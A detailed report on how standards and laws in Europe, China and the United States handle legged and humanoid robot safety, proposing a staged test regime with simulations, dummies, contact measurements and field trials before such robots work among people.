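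Under the proposed division of labour, ASTM would develop test methods, IEEE performance measures and ISO safety thresholds. The test methods have to come first, since a threshold means little until everyone measures the same thing, but ISO's timetable may not allow for that order. In September 2025 the group knew of no published standard test method specifically for humanoids, though ISO was close to finishing one on the locomotion of legged service robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, likewise found that standards lag behind the technology.

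### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to a guide by the safety-equipment maker Pilz (2023). Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 applies. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says the regulation should cover autonomous mobile machines and learned safety functions better than the directive did. The regulation protects consumers as well as workers, so unlike ISO 25785-1, it also applies outside factories.

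The regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to work in an enclosed zone, to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both. A robot that runs a blind policy and has no separate system for detecting people would not meet the second option. The regulation does not specify how reliable the devices must be or prescribe a particular test.

For most machines, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself. A European Parliament summary lists six categories that need an outside assessor. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines in which a built-in system of this kind performs a safety function.

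It is unclear which legged robots this includes. Software that detects a person and triggers a stop clearly performs a safety function, but a manufacturer could argue that a network no longer evolves once its training has ended. The status of the locomotion policy is even less clear. On a wheeled machine, the software that drives the wheels is usually separate from the safety system. A legged robot needs its balance control to complete a stop, so Prather and Keller treat balance as part of the safety system. If authorities took the same view and counted frozen networks as evolving, an outside assessor would have to examine many learned walking policies.

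The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Act treats machinery. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that AI built into machinery now falls outside the direct scope of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Toys remain within that scope, so the Act could apply directly to a robot dog sold as a toy but would not to a 129 kg humanoid.

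The Commission must instead transfer the requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that legislators have empowered it to adopt. SRD Rechtsanwälte, a German law firm, says they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, and Eurogip stresses that the ordinary safety requirements for machinery remain in force.

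Supporters of the change argued that two overlapping sets of rules would duplicate work and hinder innovation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) calls the result a two-year limbo. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes and leaves no record that would explain the failure.

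Their concern is reasonable, though the practical loss depends on whether the Commission meets its deadline. The high-risk rules for AI in products were due in August 2027, so if the delegated acts are prompt, the delay would be one year. The rules require manufacturers to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance, monitor products after sale and report serious incidents. The testing rule is the closest European law comes to requiring a measured detection rate, but it would let the manufacturer choose the measure and the threshold.

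### China and the United States

Most of the reported injuries at shows occurred in China, where the industry ministry has drafted a guideline that aims for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the draft is open for comment from 25 August to 23 September. The standards would include methods for testing and grading robots, safety governance and unique identifiers for humanoids. An identifier could help identify the robot after an accident like the one in Xiangyang, where the company running the show did not specify the model.

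The guideline is a plan for writing standards and does not itself require robot testing. Its effect will depend partly on how many of the standards become mandatory, since Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended. It defines humanoid robots by their human-like form, which would exclude robot dogs.

In the United States, the main document is the R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots. Prather and Keller found its first part to be the only safety standard that did not exclude robots with actively controlled stability. That part requires a robot to "maintain stable operation during travel", but its methods for checking this cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the robot's base. A legged robot could pass that check and still fall when it brakes for someone.

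Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the third part of the series, on the duties of companies that use the robots, appeared in September 2026. The series is voluntary and covers industrial robots. OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, has no standard specific to robots and relies largely on the employer's general duty to protect staff from recognised serious hazards. That duty does not require manufacturers to test how a robot responds to people, and it protects employees rather than spectators.

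### Who tests the robot, and when a software update counts

A new locomotion policy can change how a robot moves without altering any visible part of it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a digital change can count as a "substantial modification", and whoever makes it then takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. A change counts only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

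A customer who retrained a robot to run faster might well meet these conditions. A manufacturer that released a planned update would not, although it remains responsible for the robot's conformity. The regulation requires machines to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. After an injury, this log would help investigators establish which version was running.

Under a standard, a manufacturer that wants to keep claiming conformity has to reassess any change that affects safety and repeat the checks on the affected functions. The manufacturer usually decides for itself whether a change qualifies.

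| Rule | Test of the response to people | Who performs it | Effect of a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1, draft | None named in the public scope | Not settled | Not settled |
| ISO 10218 | Contact and safety functions of robot arms | Manufacturer or integrator | Repeat affected checks |
| ISO 3691-4 | Detection of test cylinders, for trucks only | Manufacturer | Repeat affected checks |
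| ISO 13482, final draft | No set method, according to Lee | Manufacturer | Repeat affected checks |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No set method | Manufacturer, or an outside body for some learned safety functions | New assessment after a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act | None directly for machinery | Depends on the delegated acts | Depends on the delegated acts |
| China's draft guideline | None yet | None yet | None yet |
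| US workplace law | None specific to robots | None specified | None specified |

The treatment of planned updates is a serious weakness when applied to learned controllers. Retraining the same system with a different random seed can change its collision rate, as it did with Agile But Safe. A manufacturer could therefore retrain a policy without intending to change its behaviour and release one that hits people more often than the version it tested.

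## Tests to require before legged robots share space with people

No existing rule sets a complete test of how a legged robot responds to people. Past robot failures, in public and in research, indicate what such a test should cover.

| Case | Failure | Where it lay | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree H1, Beijing 2025 | Knocked a man down and kept running | Operation; sensing or reward unclear | Dummy stepping into the lane during a handover |
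| Show robots, Xiangyang, Urumqi and Shaanxi | Struck children while performing | Operation; no sign of a working check for people | Child dummy within reach before and during a move |
| Beijing sprinters, 2026 | Braked too late and hit a wall | Timing | Braking distance from top speed |
| Agile But Safe | Collided in 44% of runs in a simulated crowd | Sensing and timing | People crossing from the side at several speeds |
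| VOP-Nav, outdoors | Collided in 2 of 15 runs | Sensing of its own position | Runs with position errors added |
| ANYmal's robust walking policy | Lost its balance under small false tilt readings | Sensing | Adversarial search |
| Go2-W, Tsukuba | Kept pushing with its wheels caught in another robot | Contact | Driving into a fixed force gauge with the command left on |
| G1 trained with forces on its hands | Arm gave way only at 51 N | Contact and reward | Pushing the arm with a force gauge |
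| Digit 5 | None published; detection rate and stopping time unknown | Unknown | People appearing at every phase of the stride |

Several of these robots succeeded by their operators' measures. The H1 kept its balance and finished third, the Go2-W completed its course, and the robot in Urumqi may have performed its kick exactly as programmed. The danger appeared only when a person, or something standing in for a person, was in the way. Tests of walking, speed or endurance therefore cannot replace tests with people or dummies.

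It takes several tests to cover these failures because their causes, their repairs and the evidence for them all differ. Better sensors would not have made the G1's arm easier to push away, and gentler arms would not have helped the sprinters brake. Accidents at shows are proof that people got hurt, but the causes are seldom known. Laboratory studies identify causes but rarely involve bystanders who don't know about the test.

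### Physical test methods that already exist

ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.06 on Legged Robot Systems* lists no active standards and one proposal, a draft test of how well a legged robot withstands pushes. The closest published test of a machine's response to people is ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2023), which is for driverless industrial vehicles. It measures what a vehicle does when something enters its path too late for it to stop. The test supports an American safety rule that requires the vehicle to start braking anyway to reduce its kinetic energy.

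The test works as follows:

1. The tester places a cylinder the size of a lower leg in the vehicle's path and checks, five times each at half and full rated speed, that the vehicle stops before touching it.
2. The vehicle sets off again, and the tester pushes the cylinder into its path from the side, inside the distance it needs to stop.
3. A light sensor switches on a lamp when the cylinder enters the path. A video camera records the lamp, the cylinder and the vehicle against a grid with 5 cm divisions.
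4. The tester reads from the video when the vehicle reacted, when it hit the cylinder and where it stopped.

An ordinary test would record only a collision, even if the robot had slowed from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s before contact and lost three-quarters of its kinetic energy. In *Grid-Video Measurement Method for A-UGV's Small Obstacle Avoidance Performance*, Yoon, Bostelman and Virts (2022) applied a video method to vehicles avoiding small obstacles. The method needs some changes for legged robots because it covers stopping but not swerving, and a tester would also have to record falls. A faster camera would help, since a robot at 3 m/s moves 10 cm between frames of a standard 30-frame-per-second camera.

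*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, requires automatic braking for pedestrians on all new light vehicles. One of its mandatory tests has a pedestrian dummy cross the road from behind an obstruction. The rule adopts an international specification for the dummies, ISO 19206-2, according to a database kept by NIST, the American measurement institute. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, uses adult and child dummies with moving limbs built to the same specification in its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* protocol.

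### A sequence of seven stages

Nobody has published a standard that combines these methods for legged robots. Cyberbotics Lab's *Safety Testing of Legged Robots* outlines a research programme that runs from simulators to laboratories and outdoor sites, but sets no pass marks for contact with people. The sequence in the table is a new proposal. The last column shows which parts have a published basis. The numbers of runs and the pass marks are judgements, except for the force limits in stage 4.

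| Stage | Measure | Runs | Condition for moving on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Matched runs in simulation | Time to first response; avoidable contacts | 2,995 | No avoidable contact | Adapted from software testing |
| 2. Uncooperative crowd in simulation | Avoidable contacts; timeouts | 10,000 | At most 83 avoidable contacts; timeouts within the buyer's limit | Published crowd tests, with yielding removed |
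| 3. Adversarial search | Avoidable contacts and their speed | Three newly trained adversaries | None finds an avoidable contact | Published for falls, new for people |
| 4. Contact measurement | Force, pressure, people knocked over | 29 per contact point | Every reading within the limits; no dummy knocked over | Published for robot arms and service robots |
| 5. Closed course with dummies | Avoidable contacts, reaction time, falls | 368 with an adult dummy, 368 with a child dummy | No avoidable contact or fall | Published for cars and driverless vehicles |
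| 6. Sensor loss and handover | Contacts, falls, time to a safe state | 29 per fault | No contact or fall | Mostly new |
| 7. Supervised field trial | Contacts; takeovers whose replay ends in contact | 300 km | None of either | Replay published for cars |

Cheap and harmless tests come first. A robot moves on to tests with dummies only if it responds to simulated people, and it is allowed near the public only if it avoids hitting the dummies.

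A contact counts as avoidable if the robot was still moving and could have stopped in time according to the stopping-distance formula. The formula should use fixed values, such as a 0.2-second delay and braking of 4 m/s². If it used each robot's own delay, robots with slower sensors would have more of their contacts counted as unavoidable. Contacts with a stationary robot go into a separate total.

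Each stage has a stated top speed, and a robot that fails can try again at a lower one. The sequence therefore sets a speed limit for a particular robot in a particular kind of place. Half of the runs should be at half speed, as in the ASTM test, because slowing down can make people at the side harder to detect, as with Agile But Safe.

Each repeated attempt gives an unsafe robot another chance to pass by luck. A tester can keep the total chance below 5 per cent by allowing 2.5 per cent for the first attempt and halving the allowance for each later one. The sample-size formula for clean runs then gives 368 runs for the first attempt, 437 for the second and 505 for the third to rule out a 1 per cent contact rate.

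### What the simulated stages should include

The matched runs show whether the robot responds to people at all. They should cover people who stand, lie down, cross from either side and approach from behind.

Nobody in the test crowd should make way for the robot. The tester should use the densest crowd expected at the site, since perception can get worse in dense crowds, where it matters most. Wu and colleagues used the simulator's exact data to check the speeds that VOP-Nav's network predicted were safe. They found that 8 per cent of the predicted safe range was unsafe in the slow setting, compared with 24 per cent in the crowded square.

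At the speeds tested, no controller in those crowd tests came close to the pass mark of about 1 per cent. The published rates probably include some unavoidable contacts, so they overstate the gap. Even so, a robot that runs through dense crowds at 2 m/s would very likely fail, and its developer would have to lower its speed or keep it away from crowds.

Stage 3 uses three adversaries because a single adversary tends to settle on one method of attack. Each controls a simulated pedestrian and sensor errors within realistic limits. If the developer retrains the policy on the failures the adversaries find, the developer must repeat the first two stages with new scenarios.

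### Why a robot that passes in simulation still needs physical tests

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, September 2026) shows how much a simulated success rate can miss. The researchers work for ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, the quadruped they studied. They trained a network to predict unsafe events, such as the robot tilting too far or hitting something with a thigh or shank. They then gave the walking policy more practice on the terrain and disturbances with the highest predicted risk, without changing its reward.

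In simulated stair climbing, the policy trained this way succeeded in 87.8 per cent of runs, compared with 86.7 per cent for the company's ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The team then sent a real robot up and down a staircase 50 times with each policy, at nearly the same speed.

| Result on the real staircase | Ordinary training | Risk-based training |
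|---|---|---|
| Trips completed | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Trips with a shank collision | 33 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Foot scuffs | 14 | 7 |

A test that counted only completed trips would have scored the two policies equally, although under one of them the robot's lower legs hit the stairs on two trips out of three. The simulated score missed this because it did not count lower-leg contact as a failure. The study did not measure collisions with people, but a tester who counts only completed trips could also miss a leg brushing someone's ankle.

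The result on the stairs comes from one policy of each kind, and 50 clean trips are still consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent. A second experiment used three separately trained policies per method, each of which crossed a 25 cm step 100 times. The risk-based method clearly reduced shank collisions, from 25.7 per cent of crossings with ordinary training to 10.7 per cent.

Testers could also start more of the adversarial runs from states with high predicted risk. In simulation, the 10% of states with the highest predicted risk were followed by a collision of the robot's torso within two seconds 6.9 times as often as the average state.

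### Contact measurements and dummies stepping out from cover

In stage 4, the robot walks into a fixed measuring device at its proposed top speed, with the velocity command left on. The tester compares the readings with the limits DGUV publishes for robot arms and repeats the test for every part of the robot likely to hit someone. Beforehand, a laboratory can compare covers more cheaply with the drop test that Wang and colleagues used for humanoid padding, which follows a standard for motorcyclists' protectors. Weng and colleagues argue that a test should not force the robot to take the blow at one chosen point in its stride, and the stage 4 test should follow this principle.

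Measuring force is not enough to judge the risk to children, because DGUV sets no limits for them. Paez-Granados and Billard estimate that the risk of a skull fracture for a child aged 3 to 12 reaches 5 per cent, the highest risk of serious injury the car industry accepts, at a closing speed of 1.41 m/s. Their model also predicts concussion in a child under 18 kg from a head impact at 0.15 m/s, so no practical speed limit makes that contact harmless. When a 133 kg vehicle hit an adult dummy's lower leg at 1 m/s, the risk of a broken shin bone was 7.7 per cent. The tester should therefore also use free-standing dummies and count how many fall.

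The closed course in stage 5 uses softer dummies that the robot can hit repeatedly. They step out from behind a wall, a parked van or a display stand at random distances. In the 736 counted runs, the dummy appears far enough away for the robot to stop. In a smaller set of runs, which follow the ASTM method, the dummy steps out later, and testers measure how soon the robot starts to brake and how much energy it loses before contact. The robot must also stay upright, since falling onto a child could be worse than walking into one.

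Some dummies should appear just before a step or ramp. In *Collision-Free Is Not Enough*, Sun, Pong and Wang (2026) note that a detour around an obstacle can bring a legged robot to the next stair at a bad angle. When they pushed a simulated robot off course before stairs, it never fell in 180 climbs when it first corrected its direction of approach, but fell nine times when it did not.

The tester should divide the runs among at least three robots of the same model, because individual machines differ. The tester can use an overhead rail with a loose tether, like the one Weng and colleagues used, to protect the robot if it falls, as long as the tether doesn't help the robot balance.

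### Faults, handovers and the first trials in public

Stage 6 repeats some of the step-outs with a fault introduced. The tester covers the lidar, freezes the camera image, adds errors to the position estimate, or cuts the radio link. ASTM's existing practice for disrupting the communications of driverless vehicles could be used for the radio fault. In the handover test, one operator hands the controls to another while the robot walks towards a dummy in the next lane. The robot passes if it reaches a safe state without touching anyone or falling. Twenty-nine clean runs per fault rule out only failure rates above 10 per cent, but the faults themselves should be rare.

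Some robots are designed to travel without live obstacle detection at times. The wheeled-legged robot built by Sun, Pong and Wang detected obstacles live on only 58 per cent of its competition route. On some stairs and around ledges it relied on a stored height map, so its planner would not have responded to a person standing there. Each operating mode therefore needs its own step-out tests, or the operator must keep people away while the robot is in that mode.

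In the field trial, a supervisor accompanies the robot and replays every takeover in simulation with a pedestrian who does not react. If the robot covers 300 km with no contact in the trial or the replays, the combined rate of real and simulated contacts is below 0.01 per kilometre at 95 per cent confidence. None of the street trials described earlier covered 20 km.

### Example: a quadruped in a shopping centre

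Suppose a company wants a 15 kg quadruped to deliver orders in a shopping centre at up to 1.5 m/s. The results in this example are invented.

In the matched runs, the robot stops for people ahead but responds late to those crossing from the side. The company adds two cameras, and the robot passes. In the simulated crowd, it makes 120 avoidable contacts in 10,000 runs at 1.5 m/s, which is too many, but only 60 at 1.2 m/s. Three adversaries then find nothing new. No dummy falls, and when the robot hits a device set up as an adult's lower leg at 1.2 m/s, the peak force is 228 N, below DGUV's limit of 260 N for a free impact. At 1.5 m/s, the force would have been about 285 N.

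On the closed course, the robot needs 0.42 metres to stop from 1.2 m/s. It avoids the adult dummy in all 368 runs but touches the child dummy twice, both times just after a turn. The company corrects the fault and lowers the top speed to 1 m/s. It must then restart stage 5 with 437 runs for each dummy, and the robot completes them all cleanly. In one of the late step-outs, the child appears 0.25 metres ahead. The robot cannot stop in time, but it slows to 0.77 m/s before contact, which cuts its kinetic energy by 40 per cent.

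In stage 6, the robot keeps walking when its camera image freezes. The company adds a check that halts the robot when new images stop arriving, then repeats the affected tests. The robot then starts its field trial and covers 17 km a day for 18 days, passing about 500 people a day. The supervisor takes over four times, and none of the replays ends in contact.

The robot may now work without a supervisor at up to 1 m/s, on the floors where it was tested and with the tested software. If someone steps out in one encounter out of 200, or 2.5 times a day, a contact rate just under 1 per cent in those situations would mean about one contact every 40 days. The centre's owner, its insurer and the local authority would have to decide whether that is acceptable. If not, about 4,380 clean runs per dummy instead of 437 would reduce the upper limit on the contact rate by a factor of ten, at the same confidence.

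### Objections to mandatory tests

Small manufacturers will object to the cost. In the example, the two attempts at the closed course took 1,610 runs, or about 54 hours at two minutes each. ASTM expects its test to need two people, a technician and an operator, which brings the total to about 108 hours of work. The equipment can be simple. ASTM's method uses a cylinder on a small cart, a printed grid, two light sensors and an ordinary video camera. Realistic child dummies are also on sale, and Euro NCAP approved one for official car tests in June (Youd, 2026, *Euro NCAP approves AB Dynamics child pedestrian ADAS test target*).

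The cost would still be a greater burden for a company that sells 20 robots than for one that sells 20,000. A shared public test site would help, as would a shorter test sequence for small, slow robots. In the model by Paez-Granados and Billard, the risk to a child's head hardly changes with the robot's mass above 20 kg but drops considerably below 10 kg. Prather and Keller advise against blocking humanoids entirely until dedicated standards exist, because developers need experience with robots among people. Developers could gain that experience in supervised trials at low speed.

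Simulated people are crude. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their moving cylinders are simpler than real participants, who may stop, turn, speed up or deliberately block the robot. The simulated stages can therefore only reject a robot, never clear it for public use. They may occasionally reject a good robot because a simulated pedestrian did something no person would do. The manufacturer should then be able to repeat that scenario with a dummy.

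Training to the test is a more serious problem, and the ANYmal study contains a possible example. The risk-based method penalised shank contacts but not foot contacts, and on the 25 cm step it produced 29.0 foot scuffs per 100 crossings, compared with 14.3 for another training method. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that contact shifted from the shank to the foot. Testers should therefore count contact by any part of the robot.

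The tests should also vary the scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) changes the pedestrian's starting point in one version of a standard test and adds a parked dark SUV just past the pedestrian's path in another. For legged robots, an outside tester could publish the ranges of distance, speed, lighting and clothing but keep the exact combinations secret. A policy that learned to stop for every dummy across wide ranges would have learned something useful, but the tester should use several makes of dummy so that recognising a particular one isn't enough to pass.

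A robot could also pass the tests by hardly moving. The limit on timeouts in stage 2 prevents this, and there is good evidence that a robot can be safe without stalling or being slow. In the simulated office, VOP-Nav timed out in 47 per cent of runs and collided in 17 per cent when the safe speeds were only in its reward. When they were also in its input, it timed out in 4 per cent and collided in 15 per cent. On the ANYmal staircase, the safer policy was as fast as the ordinary one.

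Waiting is sometimes correct, as in VOP-Nav's one outdoor timeout, when the robot waited in a very narrow passage instead of forcing its way through. Mandatory tests would probably bar running humanoids from busy pavements for now, which seems acceptable when nobody has shown that they can stop for people.

### Retesting after software updates

The hardest objection is that developers can retrain a policy in a day, while the physical tests take weeks. Relying on the previous version's results would be risky, because small changes in training can have large effects. Wu and colleagues trained VOP-Nav's perception network on half the usual data and then used it to train eight walking policies. The policies' average collision rate in the office was 22.8 per cent, almost the same as with the full data, but the standard deviation between policies doubled from 6.9 to 13.8 percentage points. A policy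 one standard deviation below the average would collide in 9 per cent of runs, and a policy one standard deviation above it would collide in 37 per cent.

Any change to the locomotion policy, navigation layer or person detection should therefore trigger stages 1 to 6 again. The simulated stages can run overnight. Ovinnikov and colleagues evaluated each policy on 1,000 simulated robots at once, so 10,000 short runs are manageable. The closed course takes about 25 hours, and the contact and fault tests perhaps another 25. The field trial that follows could be shortened to 30 km because the site and its hazards are already familiar. Changes to a display or a delivery schedule would need no retest if they cannot affect the robot's motion.

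This would allow a company to train new policies every day but release one to the public about once a month. If it discovers a dangerous fault between releases, it can return to the last version that passed or take the robots out of service until a repaired version passes. Monthly releases would delay improvements, including some that make robots safer. But the public would be sharing space with robots of known performance in the meantime, and an untested update could be much worse without anyone noticing until a robot hits somebody.
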